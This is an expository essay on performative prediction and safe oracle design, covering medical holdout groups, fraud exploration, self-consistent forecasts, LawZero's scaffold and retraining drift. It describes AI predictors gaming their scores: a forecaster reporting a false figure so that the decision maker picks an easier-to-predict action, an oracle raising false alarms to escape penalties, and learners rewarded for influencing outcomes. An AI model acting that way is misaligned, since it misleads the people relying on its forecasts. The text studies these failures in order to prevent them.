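Any method that learns from outcomes has to wait *h* years for them, but unread scoring also requires the answer to stay hidden that whole time. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions QRISK3, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. If a clinic hid a patient's score in 2026, it might have to wait until 2036 for the label. A doctor who looked up the score in 2029 and prescribed a statin would spoil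 the label. Even an unspoiled label would reflect the medical care of 2026 to 2036, which may differ from the care later patients receive.

Developers can't avoid the wait by training on early results. If the model predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack within ten years, a heart attack in 2028 provides the answer immediately, but a healthy patient's answer isn't known until the ten years are over. The early results would therefore be mostly heart attacks, and a model trained only on them would greatly overestimate the risk.

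### Withholding a risk score from some patients

Medicine has a practical counterpart to the unread episode. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment makes high-risk patients look safer than they were. This biases a model retrained on their records. To avoid the bias, a health service can choose a *holdout group* at random, give doctors no scores for the people in it, and train the next version on that group alone.

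*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues) develops this method for ASPRE, a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers that risk but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors give it only to women whose risk of pre-eclampsia is high enough. Doctors could still prescribe aspirin to women in the holdout group, but they would decide without the score. The next model would therefore learn to predict the risk under ordinary care, much as a counterfactual oracle learns to predict profit when no forecast is published.

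The health service can't simply use the outcomes of women whom doctors scored and then left untreated. Doctors may have seen other reassuring signs in those women, so their outcomes would make other women with similar records look too safe.

### The best size for a holdout group

A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total expected cost as

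ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

Here *N* is the number of people and *n* the number in the holdout group. The average cost is *k*₁ for a person without a score and *k*₂(*n*) for a person whose score comes from a model trained on *n* people. If the cost is, for example, the chance of falling ill, ℓ(*n*) is the expected number of cases.

The group of people without scores provably has a best size under four conditions. Their care must not depend on how many of them there are. More training data must always help, but each extra record must help less than the one before. A model trained on enough data must do better than ordinary care, and one trained on very little must do worse.

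As a simple example, suppose going without a score costs 1 per person, model error costs 100/*n* for everyone else, and there are 100,000 people. Then

ℓ(*n*) = *n* + (100/*n*) × (100,000 − *n*) = *n* + 10,000,000/*n* − 100

Holding out one more person adds 1 to the total loss and reduces the loss from model error by about 10,000,000/*n*², where *n* is the number of people held out. The two amounts are equal when *n* is √(100 × 100,000), or about 3,162.

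| People held out | Cost to them | Cost of model error to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 19,900 | 20,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 10,900 |
| 3,162 | 3,162 | 3,063 | 6,225 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 10,900 |

The best number of people to hold out is 3,162. Holding out 10,000, which is 6,838 too many, is as bad as holding out 1,000, which is 2,162 too few. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise erring on the large side.

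In this example the best size grows with the square root of the population, so the best share falls from 32% for 1,000 people to 3.2% for 100,000 and 0.32% for 10 million. A predictor that answers millions of similar questions could therefore hide a very small share of them, while one that serves a small specialist field would have to hide a large share or learn very little.

Because the world keeps changing, each update needs a new holdout group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that if a health service updates more often as its population *N* grows, it can keep total cost growing only in proportion to *N*^(2/3). A population 1,000 times larger would then cost about 100 times as much. Under their assumptions, if the service kept its old model or retrained on everyone, costs would grow at least in proportion to the population.

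### The pre-eclampsia calculation

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the formula to a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a model that the health service updates every five years, so *N* is 400,000. They assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women who seem to be at highest risk, and that aspirin reduces a woman's risk to 63% of what it was. Their figure for the risk without a score comes from published studies. The original ASPRE records are not public, so the researchers used synthetic data to estimate how the model improves with more training data.

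The best size for the holdout group is 12,684 women, or 3.2% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. A method that assumes less about how the model improves gives 13,313. The estimated risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354% for women in the holdout group and 2.034% for women with a score.

On these figures, about 299 women in the holdout group would develop pre-eclampsia, 41 more than if their doctors had used the new score. Among the other 387,316 women, the new score would prevent about 1,240 cases compared with having no score. The old score would still have prevented some of those cases, so only the rest count as a benefit of the holdout group. The holdout group is worthwhile if the old score would have lost more than about 3% of its benefit by going out of date.

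A health service that hasn't planned for a holdout group has worse options. SPARRA is a model that estimates a patient's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. When its developers updated it without a holdout group, they used the higher of the old score and the retrained model's score. This avoids underestimating risk but tends to overestimate it, and repeating it can raise the score for a given record but never lower it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this approach untenable in the longer term.

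### Letting suspicious payments through

The payments company Stripe scores online payments for fraud and blocks the ones with high scores. Once it blocks a payment, it can't find out whether the payment was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat describes letting a random few high-scoring payments through. A 2015 abstract by Manapat already proposed using such randomness to produce unbiased training data.

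In one illustration, the model scores a million payments and puts 100,000 of them above 50, the threshold for blocking. The software lets 5% of those through anyway, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were probably fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds turn up among the low-scoring payments, so the model flagged about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. In training, each high-scoring payment that was let through counts 20 times. Stripe allows about 60 days for labels to arrive, because cardholders need time to notice a fraud and dispute it.

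Stripe gets 905,000 labels from a million payments this way, compared with 50,000 if it hid 5% of all the scores. It can also use the outcomes of low-scoring payments, because they go through just as they would have without a model. The same method would not work for pre-eclampsia, because a low score may reassure a doctor who would otherwise have prescribed aspirin.

Stripe can reduce the cost further by letting through more of the payments it is unsure about. In another of Manapat's examples, a payment with a score of 55 has a 30% chance of going through and one with a score of 65 has a 20% chance, while almost none with a score of 100 go through. He compares this to a monthly budget for deliberately accepting fraud. Each payment let through is then weighted by one divided by its chance of going through. This method saves money but makes the estimates less certain, because a payment that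 had a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000 payments, so one surprising result can change the total greatly. If the chance were zero, there would be no evidence about payments of that kind.

Lenders have the same problem, because an applicant they reject can't default. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from the German lender Kreditech, which gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those the company had accepted in the usual way. A cheaper approach is to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved and train on the guesses. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this has only "modest potential" to improve a credit model, so it is a weak substitute for real outcomes.

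### Silent trials

A hospital can also run a *silent trial* before it starts using a model. The model makes predictions about current patients, but the hospital hides every answer so that none affects care. This amounts to unread scoring with ε at 100%, and no patient loses help that was already available. But the trial produces no more unread answers once doctors start using the model, so it can't provide labels for later updates.

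Researchers often fail to collect good labels even during silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 articles published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes the lack of formal guidelines for such trials as a concern. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents an international collaboration that promotes testing AI tools where they will be used.

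There is less evidence about what happens after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Chislett and colleagues note that holdout groups are not yet standard.

### The ethics of withholding a useful warning

Researchers usually justify assigning patients at random in a clinical trial by saying that nobody knows which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues explain that this reasoning rarely justifies a holdout group, the patients who go without a score. If the score helps patients, withholding it leaves some of them worse off, and if it doesn't help, doctors have no reason to use it. A holdout group is meant to keep the score from becoming less accurate for everyone, but most of the women who go without a pre-eclampsia score now will not benefit from the next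 version.

For many medical AI tools, nobody yet knows whether withholding the output would leave patients worse off. HealthDay (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, only three of which researchers had evaluated for clinical effectiveness. For the rest, withholding the output for a random group of patients could both show whether the tool helps and supply training data.

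Asking patients for consent would respect their choices but spoil much of the data, because people who volunteer differ from those who don't. Choosing patients at random without asking gives the best data, though Chislett and colleagues warn that it may damage trust in the health system. A health service could also choose whole hospitals at random. Every patient in a hospital would get the same standard of care, and doctors who never see scores would be less likely to apply lessons from scored patients to unscored ones. But care would differ between hospitals, and the chosen hospitals might not represent the rest.

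Whether a holdout group is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm a missing score can do. Chislett and colleagues think one could be defensible for SPARRA, because an emergency admission is usually not imminent and the score is only a small part of a doctor's decision. But the Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and they say withholding its alerts would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent. In the cost formula, *k*₁ is then infinite, so even one person in the holdout group is too many. Unfortunately, an inaccurate score also does the most harm in such cases.

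Hiding routine answers but always releasing serious warnings would weaken unread scoring as a safeguard. If developers always release answers on whole subjects, such as sepsis or bank failures, the oracle never receives training on those subjects and may be able to predict that people will read its answers. If developers release any answer that sounds alarming, the oracle can influence whether the software scores it, and could avoid every squared-error penalty by raising false alarms.

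A predictor that acts as a guardrail for AI agents has a similar problem. Suppose it warns that a software patch will damage a hospital's records. If the surrounding software hides the warning and lets the agent install the patch, the records may be damaged. If it hides the warning but still blocks the patch, there is no outcome to score. Developers could try the patch on an isolated copy of the system, but some harms might appear only in the hospital's real system. They could also follow Stripe and let through only borderline cases, but the predictor would then get no labels from unread answers about the most dangerous actions.

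### Public events that happen only once

Holdout groups work in medicine because one patient's score has little effect on another patient's health. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that a score does not affect patients for whom doctors don't use it. This assumption fails for public forecasts. An election has one result for all voters, so hiding a forecast from 3% of them does not produce a separate result that the forecast didn't influence. Depositors who never saw a forecast of a bank run may still lose their savings if other depositors read it and withdraw their money.

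The software would have to hide the forecast from everyone. If it randomly chose 5% of forecasts to stay unread, a presidential election held every four years would produce an unread forecast once every 80 years on average. Even then, polls and other forecasts would affect the label, just as a second oracle's answer would. An event that happens only once, such as a particular referendum, provides at most one label, which arrives when nobody needs the forecast any more.

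Developers could look for smaller events of the same kind. If 500 towns elect mayors on the same day, the software could hide the forecasts for 25 of them. This would work as long as news of the other 475 forecasts didn't change how people voted in those 25. No group of similar events exists for the first use of a new weapon or the collapse of a continent-wide currency.

An oracle trained on many smaller questions could still answer a question about a unique event. But if users read the answer, nobody would observe what would have happened without it. Developers would have to trust that the oracle's training carried over to that question, as they would with a predictor trained on a frozen dataset.

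Some questions about public events avoid the problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or stays silent. If a candidate leads by ten points and a forecast can shift the vote by at most two, publishing the forecast can change the margin but not the winner. Users could then safely ask who will win, but to know that the question is safe, they need a good estimate of how strongly voters will react to the forecast.

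## Predicting correctly for people who read the prediction

Frozen training data and unread-answer scoring are both meant to produce forecasts of a world that the predictor has not influenced, but people who receive a forecast live in a world where they have read it.

### When an unread answer is good enough

An unread answer stays accurate for readers who can't affect the outcome, and nearly accurate for those who have little time to react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* mentions Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons for this reason, because they expected new public health measures to hardly change the numbers in that time. But depositors can empty a bank within hours, so a forecast of a bank run may be right if nobody sees it and badly wrong the same day if people do.

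Some readers want the uninfluenced answer because they intend to change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of a run if nobody acts, and a regulator could cut that to 10% by guaranteeing deposits. The regulator needs the 90% forecast, because a 10% forecast that assumed the guarantee might make it seem unnecessary. If the 90% forecast prompts the guarantee, it will probably look wrong afterwards, even though it correctly stated the risk if nobody acted.

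A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin similarly needs to know a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia without it. An unread answer comes close, but it gives her risk under ordinary care, in which some doctors would prescribe aspirin anyway.

### Asking about every possible answer

For readers who need a forecast that allows for its own effects, LawZero divides the work between the predictor and the scaffold, the ordinary code around it. The predictor doesn't decide what to publish. It answers hypothetical questions about publishing, which Fornasiere and colleagues introduce with the words "I know you may give a different answer". The question is how likely the event would be if the released answer were *q*, and the training program asks it for many values of *q*. Bengio and colleagues write the predictor's reply in a form close to

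*Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

where *y* is the event and *x* the context. The word "do" marks an intervention, meaning that something outside the predictor sets the answer to *q*. This matters because a published forecast is normally also a clue. Anyone who learns that a well-informed predictor has announced a 90% chance of a run should suspect that the bank was already in trouble. If the software simply sets the answer to 90%, that is no evidence about the bank. The intervention may therefore change the predictor's estimates of the future, but not its estimates of the past, such as how many bad loans the bank has made.

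Training treats the released answer, *q*, as a given number. Suppose the correct reply for a released answer of 70% is 90%, and the network replies 80%. Training moves the 80% towards 90% and does not change the 70%. Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal pass back through *q*. Otherwise training could also reduce the error by changing the released answer to one that makes events easier to predict.

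Each hypothetical question has one correct reply, even if the predictor's forecasts change the world. The scaffold still has to decide what to publish, so it looks for a *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

This is the condition for a self-consistent prediction, with the predictor's estimate used in place of people's real reaction. For a yes-or-no question, the scaffold can check every whole percentage with 101 queries. Forecasts that affect one another are much harder to check, because the condition covers one question at a time. If depositors at ten banks watch all ten forecasts, there are about 10²⁰ combinations of whole percentages to check.

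### Two correct forecasts, or none

In a simplified version of the bank run that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, depositors panic if they read a forecast of 50% or more, which raises the chance of a run from 10% to 90%. At a second bank, a forecast of 50% or more makes the regulator guarantee deposits, which cuts the chance of a run from 90% to 10%.

| Released forecast | Chance of a run where depositors panic | Chance of a run where the regulator steps in |
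|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

The scaffold finds two self-consistent forecasts for the first bank, 10% and 90%. It finds none for the second, because every forecast below 50% is too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high.

If no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release one that is about as close to self-consistent as possible. At the second bank, that is a forecast of about 50%, which misses the resulting risk by 40 points. A forecast of 49.9% would leave the bank with a 90% risk, while 50% would bring the rescue, so a rounding rule could determine whether the bank survives. The scaffold would also reject the 90% warning that the regulator needed, because it misses by 80 points.

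*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can stay calibrated however abruptly people react, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. At the second bank, it could publish 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. Runs would then happen about half the time, as forecast, but the regulator would learn nothing about the danger. The paper also shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. In addition, the forecaster learns by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes, which requires the feedback that both safeguards block.

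A more useful solution is to publish a separate forecast for each possible response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it projects temperatures under several pollution scenarios. *Conditional Forecasts* gives the example of a Covid-19 warning that leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the wave. No single forecast can be right, but a pair can be if it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it. The regulator would likewise hear that a run is 90% likely without a guarantee and 10% likely with one.

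This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it specifies. It doesn't help at the first bank, where depositors respond by withdrawing their money. A forecast of what happens if they all withdraw would be correct but would give them no new information.

### Who chooses between 10% and 90%?

At the first bank, forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate if published, but publishing 90% instead of 10% raises the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. Whoever chooses between them therefore influences the outcome. The choice can also be accidental, because a search that stops at the first solution finds 10% if it starts at 0% and works up, but 90% if it starts at 100% and works down.

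LawZero replies that the predictor should never make this choice. Bengio and colleagues assign it to the scaffold, which applies explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria may refer to consequences, for example by preferring the forecast less likely to lead to a specified harm. This is steering, and Bengio and colleagues accept it because people can inspect the rule.

The rule works well at the first bank if the rule's designers have listed bank runs as a harm. With no forecast, the odds of a run are 1 to 9. Publishing a forecast of 90% would raise them to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase, so the guardrail would probably withhold that forecast. Publishing a forecast of 10% would leave the odds unchanged.

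In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". This could naturally mean taking the forecast closest to 50%, but that rule can't decide between 10% and 90%, which are equally far from it. In Oesterheld and colleagues' original version of the bank run, 60% is also self-consistent, so the rule would select it. Depositors would then face a 60% chance of a run, even though a forecast of 10% would have been equally self-consistent and kept the chance at 10%.

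The safety criterion is hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that forecasts giving a candidate a 40% or a 60% chance of victory are both self-consistent. Designers can't properly list either election result as a harm. The scaffold still has to publish one of the forecasts or stay silent, and each option may affect who wins. Auditors could confirm that the scaffold followed its rule for choosing, but they would have no neutral rule to compare that rule with. Voters would also react if the scaffold published both numbers with an explanation, and someone would have to forecast that effect.

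Auditing the selection rule also doesn't check the list of candidates, which depends on the predictor's replies. If the predictor wrongly estimates that publishing a 10% forecast would lead to a 30% chance of a run, the scaffold drops 10% from the list and leaves only 90%. The guardrail should then withhold that forecast, unless the predictor also misjudges the risk of publishing it. LawZero's safety case relies on harmful plans needing many coordinated errors, and Bengio and colleagues limit it to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. When two self-consistent forecasts lead to very different outcomes, one or two errors may be enough to cause the worse outcome.

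Withholding an answer can also be risky, though the guardrail treats it as the cautious option. The bank with the attentive regulator has a 90% chance of a run if the predictor gives no answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding an answer is risky need separate analysis.

### What a reward for accuracy would choose

If developers simply rewarded published forecasts for accuracy, the reward would act as a selection rule that nobody had written down. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a forecaster that knows how people will react and publishes the forecast with the best expected score.

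For a self-consistent forecast *o*, the expected squared error is *o*(1 − *o*). This is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the two forecasts score equally well. But if panic made a run 95% likely, the self-consistent forecast of 95% would have an expected error of only 0.0475, and the forecaster would select it and cause the panic. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always the highest or the lowest one.

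The best-scoring forecast overall is usually not self-consistent. Write *f*(*o*) for the chance of the event after someone publishes *o*, and *f*′(*o*) for the slope of that curve, which measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. Under squared error, a best-scoring forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

*o* − *f*(*o*) = *f*′(*o*) × (*o* − ½)

The left side is the forecast's error. For the biased coin whose best-scoring forecast was 83.3%, the slope is 0.2, so the error is 0.2 × 0.333, or 6.7 percentage points. The error is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50% or has no influence at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction curve is smooth and drawn at random in a sufficiently varied way, the probability of either is zero.

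The formula also limits the error to at most half the steepest slope, because a forecast can't be more than 50 points from 50%. If that slope, *L*, is below 1, the best-scoring forecast lies within *L*/(2(1 − *L*)) of the self-consistent one. With a slope of 0.2, these limits are 10 and 12.5 points. In simulations of yes-or-no questions, the worst cases reached both limits for slopes up to 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random reaction rules. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors on all five outcomes.

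Other scoring rules can shrink the error for yes-or-no questions. If the curve *g* that defines the rule has a slope of *e*^(*Ko*) at *o*, the forecaster's error is *f*′(*o*)/*K*, which developers can make as small as they like by increasing *K*. To keep the error within one percentage point when *f*′ may be as large as 1, they need *K* = 100. The rule then penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 17 million times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. A network trained this way might barely learn to forecast near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such small errors must have similarly uneven penalties, and that with three outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

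In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan uses a model that includes audits and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in that model.

Separate forecasts for each response can be manipulated too. *Conditional Forecasts* gives an example in which a decision maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports these figures honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster lowers its figure for the first action to 20%, the decision maker takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody tries the first action, so the false forecast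 is never scored.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum contest in which predictors gain only by being more accurate than their rivals. Leading the decision maker to an action whose outcome is easier to predict helps every predictor, so none gains an advantage. In toy experiments, models trained in this contest did not learn to influence outcomes, even in settings that encouraged it. But the contest scores forecasts that people have acted on, and both safeguards keep the results of such forecasts out of training.

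LawZero's method doesn't score the choice of *q*. It trains the predictor only to reply correctly about each *q*, which requires evidence about how readers would react.

### Evidence about a predictor that nobody has used

A dataset closed before deployment contains no example of anyone reading this predictor's answers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the available data generally don't show how a different model would perform once deployed. Bengio and colleagues address this by assuming that causal laws don't change. If they don't, records of what depositors did after reading newspapers, credit ratings and official forecasts can help predict how depositors will respond to the predictor's answers.

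Such records can mislead, because people don't issue warnings at random. Suppose 80 of 100 banks that received a public warning suffered a run, compared with 5 of 100 that received none. The warnings may have caused the runs, or the people issuing the warnings may have recognised which banks were already weak. The predictor has to separate these explanations before it can predict how a warning would affect a sound bank.

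Readers' reactions also depend on how much they trust the predictor. A predictor known for its accuracy might move depositors more than any newspaper has, but a new predictor has no reputation yet. Its reputation will change with use, so a reaction curve that is right in the first month may be wrong a year later.

A modest error about how readers respond can make a self-consistent forecast less accurate than an unread one. The company's profit is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the published forecast. If the predictor mistakes the 0.6 for 0.8, the scaffold publishes 21 and the company earns 16.8, a miss of 4.2. If the scaffold instead published the unread answer of 6, the company would earn 7.8, a miss of only 1.8.

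Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions "remains an open problem". The July 2026 paper makes correct answers a requirement of training. To gather evidence, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating "toy opportunities" for predictions to affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset.

They don't describe a particular experiment, but researchers could give groups of volunteers small deposits in an imaginary bank and show each group a forecast chosen at random. The choice of forecast would then reveal nothing about the bank's condition, so any difference in withdrawals would come from reading it. Measuring the chance of a run to within about five percentage points would take up to 400 groups for each forecast, so testing four forecasts on groups of ten could take 16,000 people.

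Such an experiment would fit the rules for a fixed dataset. Developers would finish it before fixing the dataset, and they would use random numbers in place of the new predictor's answers, so training would not reward any predictor for its influence. But volunteers with a few dollars at stake may react quite differently from families who read a famous predictor's forecast about the bank that holds their savings. Deploying the predictor and recording what its readers do would provide better evidence. Developers could use those records only in a later dataset, which would contain the effects of the predictor's own answers.

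## Retraining on data that earlier versions influenced

Developers who freeze a predictor's training data will eventually want a newer predictor. Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, they can train one on a larger dataset that includes records of what happened after the old predictor was deployed. They again freeze the dataset before deploying the new predictor, but it now contains the effects of the old predictor's answers.

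### What a guarantee for one run covers

Suppose version 1 learns from 1,000 records, and its published answers influence the next 200 events. Version 2 then learns from all 1,200 records. That dataset still counts as fixed, because version 2 had released no answers when the events happened. Version 1's answers influenced 200 of them, but the rule covers only a predictor's own answers.

Neither training run rewards a predictor for influencing events. Version 1 finished training before the 200 events happened, and version 2 learns about them only as facts. But version 1's answers now affect what version 2 predicts, so forecasts can drift over many runs even if training never rewards a predictor for shifting them.

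The risk of producing a dangerous predictor also adds up with each retraining. If the safety bound for one run is one in a million and developers retrain every month for ten years, the chance that at least one of the 120 predictors is dangerous could be as high as 120 in a million, or about 1 in 8,300. This sum is valid only if LawZero's assumptions hold in every run, including the assumption that nobody selected the records to make the resulting predictor cause some effect. A dangerous predictor could break that assumption for its successors by influencing which events enter the next dataset. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave the interaction of several to future work.

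### Updating the company's forecast

The company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast shows how the drift works. Once forecasts are published, it earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast each year. Developers could retrain the predictor on the latest profit alone or on every year's profit, weighted equally.

With equal weights, the first forecast is 6 and the company earns 7.8. The second forecast is 6.9, the average of 6 and 7.8. Publishing it leads to a profit of 8.34, and the average of the three profits is 7.38.

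| Forecast number | Trained on the latest profit | Trained on all profits equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 7.38 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 10.45 | 8.52 |
| 100 | 10.50 | 9.70 |

Keeping the old data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. The original record makes up half the data at the second forecast, a quarter at the fourth and 1% at the hundredth. The average stops moving only when the new profit equals the forecast, which happens at 10.5. A larger archive slows the drift further. If developers start with 20 years of profits from before anyone published a forecast, the forecast is still only 7.08 after another 20 years. They could easily mistake such small yearly changes for ordinary growth.

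Continual learning has the same effect in smaller steps. If the software moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards each new profit, the first four forecasts are 6, 6.36, 6.69 and 7.00, and later ones also approach 10.5.

### Recording the forecast beside the outcome

The drift happens because the records list profits without the forecasts that helped to produce them. Suppose developers store both:

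| Published forecast | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |

In the last two rows, raising the forecast by 1.8 raised the profit by 1.08, or 0.6 per unit. A model can then learn the rule 4.2 + 0.6*o* for years with a published forecast and keep 6 as its answer for a year without one. More years of data don't change either answer. The surrounding software can still publish 10.5 if its designers want a self-consistent forecast, but it does so by an explicit rule, not as a side effect of retraining.

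LawZero's design can include records of past answers, because in its formal language each released answer is a statement that can be true or false. Developers would have to log every answer, including those the software withheld.

Even a complete log may not separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the facts behind it. Suppose version 1 publishes each company's unread profit, *x*, and as a result the company earns 0.7*x* + 0.6*x*, or 1.3*x*. The records would be the same if forecasts had no effect and companies earned 1.3*x* anyway. Profits from before anyone published forecasts would distinguish these cases only if the companies had not changed since.

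Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which the records do separate the two effects:

- The published predictions include some random variation. If the software sometimes adds or subtracts a small random amount, any matching change in profit comes from the forecast.
- The predictions take only certain values. If a bank rounds risks to the nearest 10%, applicants at 14.9% and 15.1% are nearly identical, but a loan officer sees 10% for one and 20% for the other.
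- The deployed model was overparameterized, meaning that it had more adjustable parameters than the task needed. Its predictions can then vary in ways that the real risk does not.

In their experiments, ordinary supervised learning with the old prediction as an extra input found relationships that also held for newly deployed models. So developers can avoid the drift, but they may have to plan for it before they deploy the first version. Adding random variation also deliberately makes some published forecasts slightly worse.

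### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved a theorem about when retraining on the latest data settles down. It uses three numbers:

- ε measures how strongly the data react. Changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. They measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
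- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters change. A loss with γ above zero is *strongly convex* and has a single clear minimum.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ.

For the company, squared error gives γ = β = 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which the company meets with ε = 0.6. The forecast starts 4.5 below the stable value of 10.5, and the gap then shrinks to 2.7, 1.62 and 0.97. If each unit of forecast added 1.2 to the profit instead of 0.6, the forecasts would be 6, 11.4, 17.9 and 25.7, and would keep rising.

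Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the theorem to a 1950s result by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, which shows when a self-consistent forecast exists but not when retraining will reach it.

Retraining may not settle if any of the conditions fails. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% or more makes the regulator guarantee deposits. Publishing 90% brings the guarantee and cuts the risk to 10%. The retrained model then predicts 10%, the regulator does nothing, and the risk returns to 90%. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, for which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however weakly the predictions influence the data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that convergence is not guaranteed if one assumption fails. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem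 does not establish whether a retrained network will settle.

Old data can help when forecasts overshoot. Suppose a road has a delay of 30 minutes with no forecast, and higher forecasts keep more drivers away, so that a forecast of *o* minutes leads to a delay of 44 − 1.2*o*. Training on the latest delay gives forecasts of 30, 8, 34.4 and 2.7, which swing more and more widely. Training on all delays equally gives 30, 19, 19.7 and 19.9, which approach the self-consistent forecast of 20. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that methods using data from earlier rounds converge for a broader class of problems, and reports faster convergence on several benchmarks. Whether old data slows or speeds convergence therefore depends on how people react to forecasts.

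A constant supply of unaffected data has a lasting effect that the archive lacks, because the archive's share of the data falls towards zero. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses cases where only part of the data reacts to the model. If a share α never reacts, the condition relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). In the company example, if half of every new training set comes from similar companies without published forecasts, the forecast settles at 7.29 instead of 10.5.

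### A stable forecast is not chosen for its results

For the biased coin, retraining settles at 75%, while choosing the published forecast that scores best gives 83.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that these two kinds of solution lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data depend only weakly on the forecast.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss after deployment. For example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the data *z* average 0.8θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − *z*θ. Retraining sets θ to the latest average of *z*, so starting from 1, θ moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. The average loss after deployment is −0.3θ², which rises from −0.3 to −0.19 to −0.12 and approaches its maximum of 0 at the stable point.

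A process that selected models for the results of deploying them would not end at the worst model. The example therefore supports the view that plain retraining does not tend toward outcomes that suit the model. However, retraining can still lead to a bad outcome for users.

### Selection among competing learners

Krueger and colleagues ran the early experiments on outer selection. In their toy problem with two random numbers, a guess above 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and reduces it by 1 in the next.

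Ordinary gradient descent passed this test by avoiding the trade, but *population-based training* often failed it. This method trains many learners at once, checks their performance at regular intervals and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still used gradient descent on its current error. The method failed more often with large populations and with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that guesses high by chance, and frequent selection creates more opportunities to copy it.

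Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move.

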